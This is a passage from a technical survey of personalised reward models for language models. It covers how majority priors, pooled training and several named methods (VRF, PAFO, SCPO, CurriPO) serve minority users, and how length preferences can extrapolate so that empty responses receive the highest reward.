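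This theorem concerns a fixed set of users who all keep giving feedback, and it shows that learning is slower without diversity. It does not prove that a model can never represent a taste missing from its training data. The claim about newcomers follows instead from the frozen features in the example above. Kang's simulation of online learning also provides little evidence about failure, since its ten users satisfy the condition.

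Rare tastes can meet the condition and still be hard to learn. Kang's measure of diversity weights users by how often they appear. If only 1% of interactions come from users who reveal a direction, that direction counts as covered, but the evidence about it builds up slowly.

One of Barreto and colleagues' comparisons suggests that pooled training fails to learn the features needed to predict new users' preferences. When they fitted only the final layer of a trained pooled model to each new user, it did no better than the unadapted pooled model. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, the two preferences cancel in the pooled data, and the model gains little from representing length. Training with user labels preserves this disagreement. In the main experiment, each simulated user was equally likely to like or dislike each of 13 features, so the training raters included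 many on both sides of every feature. The 500 new users therefore had new combinations of tastes that the raters already held.

### The pull towards the majority

Even when the model has the right features, it must estimate a newcomer's weights from a few choices. Models commonly start with a prior, a distribution of plausible weights based on other users, and update it with each choice.

Let w be a user's weight on length, where one unit is the difference in length between the two answers in each comparison. Suppose that the weights of the training users follow a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 0.25. Most people like longer answers, and only about 2% have a negative weight. A new user then picks the shorter answer every time. After n choices, the most probable weight is the one that maximises

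−2(w − 1)² − n log(1 + e^w)

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the choices. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(1 − w) = nσ(w). The table shows the solutions for this prior and for a neutral prior with mean zero and the same variance. The neutral prior is equivalent to the ridge penalty from the previous section with λ = 2.

| Choices, all for the shorter answer | Weight, majority prior | Predicted probability of choosing the shorter answer | Weight, neutral prior | Predicted probability of choosing the shorter answer |
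|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 27% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 40% | −0.4 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50% | −0.7 | 66% |
| 16 | −0.5 | 62% | −1.0 | 74% |
| 30 | −1.0 | 73% | −1.4 | 81% |

Under the majority prior, the model predicts that this user will choose the longer answer until they have chosen the shorter one eight times, at which point the prediction is an even split. A system that used the model after four choices would therefore give long answers to someone who had rejected them every time. Under the neutral prior, the model correctly predicts a preference for shorter answers after the first choice.

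The number of choices needed to cancel the prior is twice the prior's mean divided by its variance, here 2 × 1/0.25 = 8. A minority user needs more choices when the other users agree more closely. With a variance of 0.0625, the number would rise to 32.

The majority prior is still a sensible choice on average. If it describes the population correctly, about 81% of the people who pick the shorter answer four times in a row prefer longer answers and made those choices by chance. Replacing the majority prior with the neutral one would help the 2% but make early predictions worse for most other users. Developers can't avoid this trade-off by dropping the prior, because a weight fitted to unanimous choices without a penalty grows without limit.

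The prior can be implicit. VPL's encoder learns from the training users which tastes are common, and P-RLHF's generic embedding reflects all users' comparisons. Neither has a single variance from which to calculate how strongly it pulls a particular minority user towards the majority, so this has to be measured.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single fitted weight doesn't show how little evidence supports it. In the length example, the most probable weight after four choices is 0.4, but the full distribution gives a 19% chance that the user prefers shorter answers, up from 2% at the start. Given that chance, a developer could ask for more comparisons before settling on long answers.

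Variational reward factorisation (VRF), Lee and colleagues' method, builds such a distribution into a reward-feature model. An encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a shared space of preferences. VRF combines these into one distribution for the user, giving narrower ones more influence, and this combined distribution narrows as the user makes more comparisons. The same space contains a few shared preference styles, 8 or 12 in the experiments, each with its own distribution and reward function. A user's weight on a style depends on how closely the user's distribution matches the style's in position and width. A user with a single comparison therefore still gets a full set of weights, based on styles learned from other users.

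VRF also makes less confident predictions when a user's styles disagree about a pair. It divides the predicted reward difference by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the difference across styles, calculated with the user's weights. Suppose a user is split evenly between two styles, one favouring the first response by 4 and the other favouring the second by 2. The average difference is 1, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing the first response. The variance is 9, so the adjusted difference is 0.47 and the chance falls to 62%. During training, this reduces the influence of pairs on which the styles disagree.

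Lee and colleagues tested VRF on PersonalLLM, where each simulated user's preferences are a weighted mixture of ten reward models. With the most diverse users, VRF predicted 95.1% of the choices of users outside the training set, compared with 90.5% for a pooled model. VPL, LoRe and the ideal-point model PAL scored below the pooled model, between 86.9% and 89.3%. PReF reached 94.4% on its training users but 81.1% on new ones, whose weights it had to fit from nine comparisons. On PRISM's ratings from real people, VRF's lead over the pooled model for new users was much smaller (61.6% to 60.2%).

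Better uncertainty estimates do not correct a prediction that favours the wrong response. Dividing a reward difference by a positive number brings the probability closer to 50% but never changes which response has the higher reward. When VRF scores responses for a user, it uses the plain weighted sum, so this division has no direct effect on which response best-of-n selects.

VRF also cannot represent a taste that none of its shared styles contains. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so every user's inferred reward is a weighted average of the shared styles. If all the styles favour longer answers, every inferred reward does too. The reported uncertainty may not reveal this problem, because the combined distribution narrows with every comparison, even when the comparisons point to different parts of the space. Contradictory choices produce a wide distribution only if the encoder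 assigns a wide one to each choice.

Lee and colleagues found that VRF's predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely than the pooled model's in most settings. On PRISM, the typical gap was 8.4 percentage points for the pooled model and 2.7 for VRF. On the larger of two TL;DR training sets, VRF's gap was slightly larger, at 12.2 points against 11.6. These figures average over all users, so they can be low even when predictions for a small group are overconfident.

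## How much less accurate personalised models are for minority users

Accuracy averaged over all users can hide a model's failures for a minority, so in June 2026 Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy separately for minority and majority users. They compared six existing training methods with their own, PAFO, which aims to help the minority without harming anyone else.

### Two simulated populations

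The first population comes from Personal-LLM and has 100 simulated users, each of whom scores responses with a weighted mixture of ten reward models. Each user sees eight responses to a prompt, chooses the one with the highest weighted score and rejects the one with the lowest. Every user supplies 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. The weights come from a distribution that puts almost all of a user's weight on a single reward model, so the 100 users are almost copies of ten distinct users.

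Zhao and colleagues define a user's support rate as the average share of other users who would have made the same choices. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority, and the other 85 form the majority. About ten users copy each reward model, so the 15 minority users probably have only one or two different tastes between them.

The second population uses DSP, a dataset with five responses to each prompt in different styles. Each of 500 simulated users has a favourite style and always chooses it over another style picked at random. The majority consists of the 60% of users who prefer an academic style and the 25% who prefer a business style. The minority consists of three groups, each 5% of users, who prefer an entertaining style, a literary style or the plain original response.

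The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of models that all start from Qwen3-4B, an open language model. In GPO (Group Preference Optimization), a small extra network learns to predict a user's choices from a few past examples. The last row shows one component of PAFO tested alone.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
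| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

The pooled model is 31 percentage points less accurate for minority users than for majority users on Personal-LLM, and 47 points less accurate on DSP. P-RLHF narrows these gaps to 19 and 9 points, whereas VPL and GPO leave them about the same or widen them.

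### Worse than guessing

On DSP, the pooled model is right in only 31% of comparisons for minority users, meaning that it gives the higher reward to the response they preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a system that used these rewards to choose between two responses would serve minority users worse than one that chose at random.

This happens because the groups differ in size. Users pick an academic response over a literary one 12 times as often as the reverse, so a pooled model that fits the DSP choices exactly ranks academic style first, business style second and the three minority styles tied for third. Half of a literature lover's test comparisons are against an academic or business response, and the model gets all of these wrong. The other half are against another minority style, where the model is right half the time by chance. The expected accuracy for minority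 users is therefore 25%, and the same calculation gives 93% for the majority. The measured figures of 31% and 79% are less extreme, presumably because the trained model does not recognise the styles perfectly.

VPL and GPO receive information about the user, yet their accuracy on DSP is within about two points of the pooled model's for both groups. Posterior collapse would produce this pattern in VPL, but Zhao and colleagues did not test for it. P-RLHF may do better for the minority because it fits each training user's embedding directly, whereas VPL and GPO infer the user's taste through a shared network.

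A group average can also hide large differences between users. VPL's 50.33% for the Personal-LLM minority could mean that it is near chance for all 15 users, or that it is usually right for some and usually wrong for others. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each user's accuracy to their support rate. On Personal-LLM, for each ten-point drop in support rate, the fitted accuracy drops by 7.7 points under the pooled model, 8.0 under GPO, 5.2 under P-RLHF and 4.2 under PAFO. PAFO therefore only weakens the link between accuracy and popularity on this dataset, although they write that it breaks the link.

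### Training specialists and merging them

PAFO starts with an ordinary personalised model trained on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority supplies most of the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist. PAFO then trains a copy of it further on minority users' comparisons alone to make a minority specialist, which is 13 to 16 points more accurate for the minority than the original model. The extra training makes the copy less accurate for the majority, and on DSP its accuracy for them falls to 49%, no better than guessing.

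Developers could keep both models, but they would need to know which group each new user belongs to. PAFO instead combines the specialists through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of others, its teachers. The student begins as a copy of a minority specialist and then trains on everyone's comparisons. For each comparison, the teacher is the specialist for that user's group. If m is the teacher's reward margin, meaning the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the student learns to predict the user's choice with probability σ(m). A second part of the loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded choice:

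loss = α × Bradley-Terry loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss

The student receives a user embedding and some of the user's past choices but no group label, so it can serve users whose group is unknown.

The distillation term also limits the student's reward gaps. If a user always makes the same choice on a given pair, the Bradley-Terry loss alone sets no limit on the gap, but with the combined loss the best prediction is α + (1 − α)σ(m), where m is the teacher's margin. If m is 1 (so σ(m) is 0.73) and α is 0.5, the best prediction is 0.87 and the best gap is about 1.9. However, this limit depends on the teacher's margin, which is learned with the ordinary loss and has no such limit.

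Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of PAFO matter. When the majority's model was the only teacher, minority accuracy stayed close to P-RLHF's, at 71.33% on Personal-LLM and 69.60% on DSP. When the student trained on the recorded choices without distillation, minority accuracy rose to 73.67% on Personal-LLM but fell to 67.40% on DSP. Separate teachers for each group therefore seem to matter, particularly on DSP.

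PAFO, which serves both groups with one model, keeps only about a third of the minority specialist's accuracy gain over P-RLHF. On Personal-LLM, PAFO raises minority accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 16.3 for the specialist. On DSP, the gains are 4.8 and 13.1 points.

### Whether any group loses

PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. The abstract of Zhao and colleagues' paper reports higher accuracy for both groups. This is true on both datasets relative to P-RLHF, the model that PAFO builds on. Relative to the pooled model, however, majority accuracy on DSP falls from 78.76% to 78.72%. The percentages are consistent with 8,500 majority test comparisons, which would make the difference about four comparisons. That is too small to show that the majority is worse off, but it does not show a gain either.

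The other differences need similar care, because Zhao and colleagues give no error bars. The Personal-LLM minority has 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, or 300 in total. PAFO scores 75.00% there and reweighting scores 73.33%, a difference of five comparisons. Even if all 300 were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The DSP minority is larger, and its accuracy rises from 31% under the pooled model to 74% under PAFO, a difference far too big to be chance.

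Results for two broad groups can also hide losses for some users. The DSP majority includes users who prefer academic style and users who prefer business style, so a gain for one subgroup could offset a loss for the other. The minority figure combines three preferences, so it could hide losses too.

Zhao and colleagues also argue theoretically that PAFO's updates approximate a direction that improves the model for every group. Their proof requires each teacher to give the recorded choice at least as high a probability as the student does, which training does not guarantee. The proof concerns the direction of an update, not the accuracy of the finished model, so the evidence that no group ends up worse off comes mainly from the experiments.

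### When sharing helps most users and hurts one

A year earlier, Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, starting from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. One method trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone, so data from other users can neither improve the model nor bias it towards those users' tastes.

The datasets differ in how much users disagree. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users have opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and on every pair at least one disagrees with the others. With 50,000 training samples, the pooled model reached 49% accuracy on P-SOUPS, individual models 80% and P-RLHF 86%. On TL;DR, where five real annotators mostly agree, the three methods reached 64%, 62% and 68% with 35,000 samples. When users disagreed, P-RLHF needed a lot of data to benefit from sharing across them. With 1,000 samples on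 P-SOUPS, it reached 55%, compared with 74% for individual models.

This version of Personal-LLM has eight users, each of whom follows one reward model. User 8 is a clear minority user, agreeing with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The table compares accuracy for User 8 with the average for the other seven.

| Method | User 8 | Average of the other seven users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% |
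| User's ID added to the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| Individual model | 71% | 82% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

P-RLHF is about 6 points more accurate than individual models on average for the other seven users, but 14 points less accurate for user 8. Its average over all eight users is still higher, so a developer who looked only at that average would choose P-RLHF even though it serves the minority user worse.

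GPO is the best method for user 8, but on Zhao and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM it was the worst for the minority, at 34%. The two versions have different users, base models and amounts of data, and user 8 is only one minority user, which is weak evidence about a method. GPO also scored below chance for two of the other seven users, with 46% for user 2 and 49% for user 7, while the pooled model reached 82% and 58% for them. VPL's accuracies are identical to the pooled model's for all eight users. Posterior collapse could explain this, but so could an error in the table, so the comparison is little help in judging VPL.

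Dong and colleagues also tested new users on Personal-LLM. With 30 comparisons from a new user, GPO reached 83% accuracy, close to the 85% of individual models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73%, and briefly retraining the pooled model on the new user's choices gave 71%, both slightly below the unadapted pooled model's 74%. The paper doesn't break these results down by how rare the new user's taste is, so they don't show how quickly GPO adapts to a new minority user.

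### Changing how much each choice counts

Reweighting, a simpler remedy than PAFO, multiplies the loss on minority users' comparisons by a number above 1 so that each comparison counts for more. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it raised minority accuracy over P-RLHF by about 3 points on both datasets. Majority accuracy fell by 2 points on DSP but rose by 0.8 on Personal-LLM.

The experiment used only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Even with the largest, a minority that supplies 15% of the comparisons accounts for only about 19% of the total weight. The reported results are for whichever weight gave the best majority accuracy while still improving fairness. Larger weights might help the minority more and hurt the majority more, so the experiment does not show how much reweighting can help the minority. Like PAFO, reweighting requires developers to know during training who the minority users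 are.

Another approach limits the difference between groups. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes Faro, which trains a reward model under fairness constraints for groups defined by attributes such as gender or race. In one version, the average probability the model gives to the recorded choices must be nearly equal across groups. Training adds a penalty when the difference exceeds a set tolerance, and the penalty grows for as long as it does.

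Choi and colleagues trained Faro on PRISM and tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the correct answer to these is that there isn't enough information. Scoring the answers with a Faro reward model built on Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B reduced the bias score on these questions from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy changed little, from 63.91% to 63.20%. With Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, bias fell from 11.91 to 9.15 and accuracy rose from 42.14% to 46.55%. Because the baseline in both cases is the original language model, part of the change may come from training on PRISM rather than from Faro's fairness constraint.

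Lower bias on BBQ means that a model relies less on stereotypes about the people in a question, not that it predicts minority users' choices better. Faro also needs a label for every group it protects, and rare tastes may not match demographic groups. Developers can also satisfy an equality constraint by making predictions worse for the better-served group. The guarantee is weakest for small groups because its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so a group with 100 comparisons has ten times the sampling error of one with 10,000.

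### Reward models for individual countries

Similar conflicts arise when developers adapt a reward model to a country rather than a single user. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada on choices from PRISM. They started from OpenAssistant's general reward model, which predicted 58.55% of choices on average across the seven countries. Further training on each country's own data raised the average to 62.12%.

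Oh and colleagues tested the country models on the comparisons where people's choices contradicted the general model's predictions. The general model scores 0% on these by definition. The country models scored 27.37%, so they still made the same wrong prediction as the general model on nearly three quarters of them. Since these comparisons make up about 41% of the total, the country models must have predicted roughly 87% of the remaining choices correctly. Most of their correct predictions were therefore ones that the general model also got right.

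By contrast, training only on the contradicting comparisons raised accuracy on that kind of comparison to 63.01% but lowered overall accuracy to 46.87%. The minority specialist in PAFO has the same problem, in that a model that concentrates on what makes a group different loses accuracy on the preferences the group shares with everyone else.

Oh and colleagues' own method, SCPO, removes many of the comparisons on which the country's preference matches the general model's. It then gives less weight to a choice the further the general model scores it below the alternative. At the standard setting, a choice scored 2 points lower gets a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.14. Oh and colleagues reason that a large gap may reflect an annotator's mistake or an extreme view. But a rare and sincere preference can produce the same gap, and SCPO discounts it too.

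The best version of SCPO reached 63.42% overall, 1.3 points more than ordinary training on the country's data, and 28.69% on the contradicting comparisons. With a larger starting model, Tülu 3, this advantage almost disappeared. The general model scored 62.55%, ordinary country training 62.86% and the best version of SCPO 63.01%. These averages don't measure accuracy for minority users within a country, whose choices may differ from their compatriots' as much as from the general model's.

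### From accuracy to better responses

Higher accuracy matters to users only if it leads to better responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this link with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For every question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it prefers the first.

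The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, also from Gemini-3-Flash. Fine-tuned personalised models did worse, with VPL and GPO between 58% and 68% and the ideal-point model PAL close to 50%. A model can pick many of the right answers on this benchmark by recognising general quality rather than the user's preferences. Most of the models received no information about the user and still did much better than chance. Human raters also gave the chosen answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

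Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to improve a small language model's responses, first through best-of-16 and then through reinforcement learning. A larger language model judged how well the responses covered each user's points. The rank correlation between the reward models' benchmark accuracy and the quality of the responses was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the six models in the same order.

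Ma and colleagues describe the link as strong, and their benchmark predicted response quality better than two earlier ones, whose correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. They also report better agreement on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They point out that each model's accuracy rests on hundreds of comparisons, which makes the accuracies precise. The ranking still contains only six models, however, so the result is compatible with either a moderate link or no link.

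### Accurate rewards that training cannot use

A language model may learn little even from an accurate reward model if a user's favourite kind of response almost never comes up during reinforcement learning and the responses that do come up all score about the same. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a proof by Razin and colleagues that this can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

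In August 2026, Kim and Choi showed how this can leave some users without a suitable result. Their experiments used simulated robots instead of language models. Each simulated user had a favourite running speed, and sometimes also a preferred energy use or height. Satisfaction fell from 1 towards 0 as the robot's behaviour moved away from these preferences. Each user had a separate reward model, trained on pairwise choices until its accuracy on held-out comparisons was at least 90%.

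With ordinary reinforcement learning against these accurate models, users who wanted the robot to move slowly were fairly satisfied, but those who wanted it to run fast were not. For a user with a target speed of 5, satisfaction was 0.001, and it stayed there when Kim and Choi increased the training budget from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. A bonus for exploring new behaviour helped some of the poorly served users but did not close the gap.

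Their solution, CurriPO, first trains the robot for intermediate users, whose goals are easy to reach, and saves each resulting version. For each harder user, it then starts training from the saved version that already suits that user best. With 12 users who differed only in preferred speed, average satisfaction rose from 0.34 to 0.51, and the gains went mainly to users whom ordinary training had served badly. When Kim and Choi put the intermediate users in random order, satisfaction fell sharply.

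The poorly served users in this experiment were those who preferred fast running, which was hard to learn because it was far from what the untrained robot did. They were not a minority in the sense used here, since preferred speeds were spread evenly over a range. A language model could serve a minority user poorly for the same reason if the reference policy rarely produces the kind of response they like. This is a prediction, because Kim and Choi leave language models for future work.

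### What accuracy cannot show about extrapolation

The accuracies for PAFO and for the methods in Dong and colleagues' study come from test comparisons that use the same kinds of response as the training comparisons. They measure how well a model predicts choices inside the comparison range, but a model can predict those choices perfectly and still assign absurd rewards outside it.

Suppose a user likes short answers but has only compared answers of 100 to 300 words. One reward model subtracts 1 point for every 100 words. Another, an ideal-point model, subtracts 1 point for every 100 words that an answer is above or below a favourite length of 80 words. For any two answers in the comparison range, the two models give exactly the same reward difference. They therefore have the same predicted probabilities, accuracy and loss, and more comparisons in that range can't distinguish them. But the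 first model scores a 10-word answer above every answer the user has seen, while the second scores it below a 100-word answer.

Higher accuracy for minority users can make extrapolation more of a concern. If a user prefers shorter answers, a pooled model that has learned the majority's preference for longer answers will give them answers that are too long but not degenerate. A model that has correctly learned the user's preference may extend it to answers that are far too short, like the empty summaries in Li and colleagues' experiment.

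## When an empty response gets the highest reward

An invented user who likes short answers shows how an ordinary preference can give an empty response the highest reward.

### A taste for brevity, extrapolated to nothing

The user in this illustration compares answers of 100 to 400 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Their true utility for an answer of L tokens, which is the reward a perfect model would assign, is

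U(L) = 2(1 − e^(−L/30)) − 0.01L

The first term is the value of the content, which rises quickly over the first few dozen tokens and then levels off at 2, because most of what this user needs fits into a short answer. The second term subtracts one point for every 100 tokens the user has to read. Utility peaks near 57 tokens.

Between 100 and 400 tokens, the content term rises only from 1.93 to 2.00, so the user's choices depend almost entirely on the effort of reading. A linear reward of −0.01L fits these choices closely. The table shows this reward plus 2 to make the columns easier to compare, since adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its predictions.

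| Length in tokens | True utility | Linear reward plus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 28 | 0.93 | 1.72 |
| 57 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 300 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 400 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

For every pair of lengths in the comparison range, the linear reward gives a choice probability within 1.5 percentage points of the true one. For example, it predicts that the user will choose a 100-token response over a 200-token one 73.1% of the time, and the true figure is 71.7%. Developers would need roughly 8,000 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level.

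The linear reward predicts that the user would choose an empty answer over a 100-token one 73% of the time, but the true figure is about 28%. The gap is this large even though the user is indifferent between an empty answer and a 200-token one, and prefers an empty answer to a 300-token one.

Some of the extrapolation is useful. Shortening the response from 100 tokens to 57 makes the user better off, as the linear reward predicts, and any length between about 28 and 100 tokens is at least as good as 100. A developer who kept the model within the comparison range would lose that improvement. The linear reward goes wrong because it keeps rising as the response gets shorter, even when further shortening makes the user worse off.

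More choices of the same kind can make the error worse. If the user picks a 100-token answer over a 400-token one, training tends to make the weight on length more negative, which widens the empty answer's lead over the 100-token answer. With the empty answer's score fixed at zero, the winner's score falls. This violates monotonicity, the property that winning a comparison never lowers a response's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) reports that plain Bradley-Terry is monotone but gives no score to responses that nobody evaluated. It also shows that a model that does generalise can be monotone when the only information about a response is its category, but length is not a category in this sense.

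### What the failure requires

An empty answer gets the highest reward in the illustration because the reward keeps rising as answers get shorter, none of the comparisons include answers close to zero tokens, and no other feature penalises missing content. In a real system, any of these conditions could be false.

The reward need not rise steadily, because a reward model built on a neural network need not be linear in length. An empty answer is an unfamiliar input, so its score is whatever the network happens to compute. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward varies with length in pooled reward models trained on 30,000 samples from HH-RLHF. It fitted a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The fitted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases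 fell slightly. For a user who likes long answers, the reward therefore stops rising at some point, but the curve does not flatten at the short end, where it is steepest.

Comparisons that include empty or nearly empty responses are rare because developers usually collect comparisons between answers from competent language models, which seldom return nothing. The training data in Li and colleagues' experiment contained no empty summaries. Their personalised model's implicit reward still ranked 94% of the minority workers' held-out comparisons correctly, so the accuracy test did not show that the same model would return empty summaries to those workers. A dataset that includes some truncated or failed generations may protect against this better than a carefully cleaned one, if users compared those failures with real answers.

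A feature measuring how much of the needed content an answer covers would also fix the invented user's reward model. With a weight of 2 on this feature, the model would reproduce the true utility exactly. But choices between 100 and 400 tokens provide very little information about this weight, because coverage hardly varies over those lengths. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for a Bradley-Terry model with several reward dimensions in *The Missing Coefficients*. Choices carry no direct information about directions in which the compared responses do not differ, so the number of comparisons alone does not determine how uncertain a user's weights are.

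The weight on content then stays close to its prior value. With a neutral prior, centred on zero, content adds almost nothing to the reward. A prior based on other users gives content a positive weight, since most people want their question answered. This pull towards the majority delays learning that a user likes short answers, but it also protects that user against empty ones.

Even the right weight on content can be too small if the model overestimates the cost of reading. With a content weight of 2 and a cost of c per token, the best length is

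30 × ln(2 / (30c))

and it reaches zero once c is about 0.067. A user who always picks the shorter answer has no finite best-fitting c, as with any complete separation, so the fitted value depends on the penalty. The weak penalty that gave −5.6 per 100 words in the earlier example would, with tokens in place of words, put the best answer at 5 tokens.

### Why minority users are more exposed

A reward for someone who likes long answers also extrapolates badly, but the result is usually milder. Zhao, Cai and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to label training pairs for DPO, starting from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model's answers averaged 254 tokens, compared with 174 when they first removed the effect of length from the reward model. The longer answers were wordy but usable. GPT-4 rated them above the starting model's answers 62% of the time, or 59% after a correction for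 its bias toward longer answers. An answer can be shortened only until it reaches zero tokens, where it has no value, and lengthening it by a similar amount doesn't make it equally worthless.

The comparison range probably also favours the majority. Language models write answers of roughly the length that most people want, so a typical user's favourite length lies inside the range. Someone who likes 250 tokens will choose that length over both 100 and 400, which reveals the peak. The invented user, whose favourite is 57 tokens, chooses the shorter answer in every pair, so those choices don't reveal where the peak is. This argument follows from how developers collect comparisons, and none of the experiments described so far tests it directly.

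Learning the features from data adds another danger. People who prefer long answers do so partly because they contain more content, so a shared feature learned mostly from their choices may combine length and content. A positive weight on that feature does no harm, since it rewards both. A user who dislikes only the extra words gets a negative weight on the whole feature, so the model also rewards leaving out content.

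The flattening that Zhao and Cai's group measured would make this worse. Suppose the shared feature rises by 1 between 0 and 100 tokens but by only 0.25 between 100 and 400. A user chooses 100-token answers over 400-token ones 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1. The model needs a weight of −4 to produce that gap from a feature difference of 0.25. It then scores the empty answer 4 points above the 100-token one and predicts the user would choose it 98% of the time. The model turns a mild preference into an extreme one because it applies a weight estimated between 100 and 400 tokens to shorter answers, where the feature changes much faster.

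Pooled models are also worse at recognising good short answers than good long ones. Zhao, Cai and colleagues split their test comparisons by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. The ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people in 81% of comparisons where they preferred the longer response and 57% where they preferred the shorter. For the model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%. A personalised model that starts from these models' features has learned relatively little about what separates a concise answer from an inadequate one.

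### When the majority's reward changes sign

In the extreme case, a user's fitted reward is the majority's reward multiplied by a negative number. Such a model can look excellent when judged by accuracy. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, non-personalised DPO ranked only 25% of the minority workers' comparisons correctly. Multiplying its implicit reward by a negative number would reverse every ranking and raise that figure to 75%, without further learning.

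But the majority's reward also includes things this user values. Suppose that most people's reward is q + L/100, where q is the quality of the content and L is its length, and that every answer in the data has q = 3. The user values quality as much as everyone else but dislikes length, so their true utility is q − L/100. If the model's only feature is the majority's reward, a weight of −1 predicts this user's choices exactly, because quality never varies in the data.

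An empty answer has no quality and no length, so the majority's reward for it is 0, compared with 4 for a competent 100-token answer. After the reversal the scores are 0 and −4, and the model predicts that the user would choose the empty answer 98% of the time. The user's true utilities are 0 and 2, so the correct figure is 12%. False statements and gibberish also have a low majority reward, so they would score well too, because the reversal ranks responses in the opposite order to the majority's reward.

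People who disagree with the majority about everything must be very rare, but people who disagree only about the few things that vary in the data are much more common. A model with too few features cannot distinguish these two groups by their choices alone. Adding features helps only if other users' choices separated quality from length during training.

### Simulated users for whom nothing is best

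An empty answer is a mistake only if the user doesn't want it. Li and colleagues reason that, for their three workers who prefer short summaries, the shortest possible summary has the highest reward, so the ideal personalised model returns an empty one. When the trained model did this, they described it as correct extrapolation beyond the training data. That description is fair if the workers always prefer the shorter summary, but wrong if they like brevity only up to a point. Workers with either preference could make identical comparisons.

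The same issue arises less obviously with the synthetic users of Barreto and colleagues, who like or dislike each of 13 features. By default, each user likes a given feature with probability 0.7, so about 30% of users dislike length. The set of possible responses formally includes the empty string, so we can ask how these users would rate an empty response.

The first feature is the length of the response. Two more are the average sentence length and the average word length. The other ten are proportions:

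- the shares of characters that are vowels or punctuation
- the share of transitions between words that alliterate
- the shares of words that are adjectives, adverbs, verbs or nouns
- the shares of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt, antonyms of one, or repeats of one

Barreto and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and then subtract its median.

None of the 13 features measures whether an answer is correct or does what the prompt asks, so removing content doesn't directly lower the reward for a user who dislikes length. The features that are averages or proportions are undefined for an empty answer because they involve dividing by zero, so the answer's score depends on how the software handles that case. If the software substitutes zero before scaling, the empty answer has the lowest possible value of every feature and gets the highest possible reward for a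 user who dislikes all 13. About one user in six million dislikes all 13 at the default setting, compared with one in 8,192 if users were equally likely to like or dislike each feature.

Most users who dislike length like several other things, and for them a very short answer would usually beat an empty one. For example, someone who dislikes length and vowels but likes adjectives would strongly prefer the single word "dry", which is almost as short as possible, is an adjective, and has no vowels if y does not count as one. If the software instead gives undefined features their median value, the empty answer is rewarded only for its length, and one-word answers like this beat it by even more.

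So for many of these users a degenerate output is close to the best response, and a reward model that scored it highly would be correct. The experiment was not designed to test whether a reward model scores degenerate outputs too highly for a user. Barreto and colleagues chose features that a program can compute unambiguously and that are neither good nor bad in themselves, and their best-of-n test drew its candidates from two ordinary language models. Testing for that error would require users who like brevity only up to a point, along with their reactions to answers shorter than that.

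### Giving the reward a peak

The most direct repair is a reward that can fall again. An ideal-point model gives each user a favourite point and lowers the reward with distance from it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, use this idea in one of their two designs, PAL-A. A shared network f maps responses and user preferences into a common space, and the predicted choice depends on which response lies closer to the user's point a:

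P(y over y') = h(‖f(y') − f(a)‖² − ‖f(y) − f(a)‖²)

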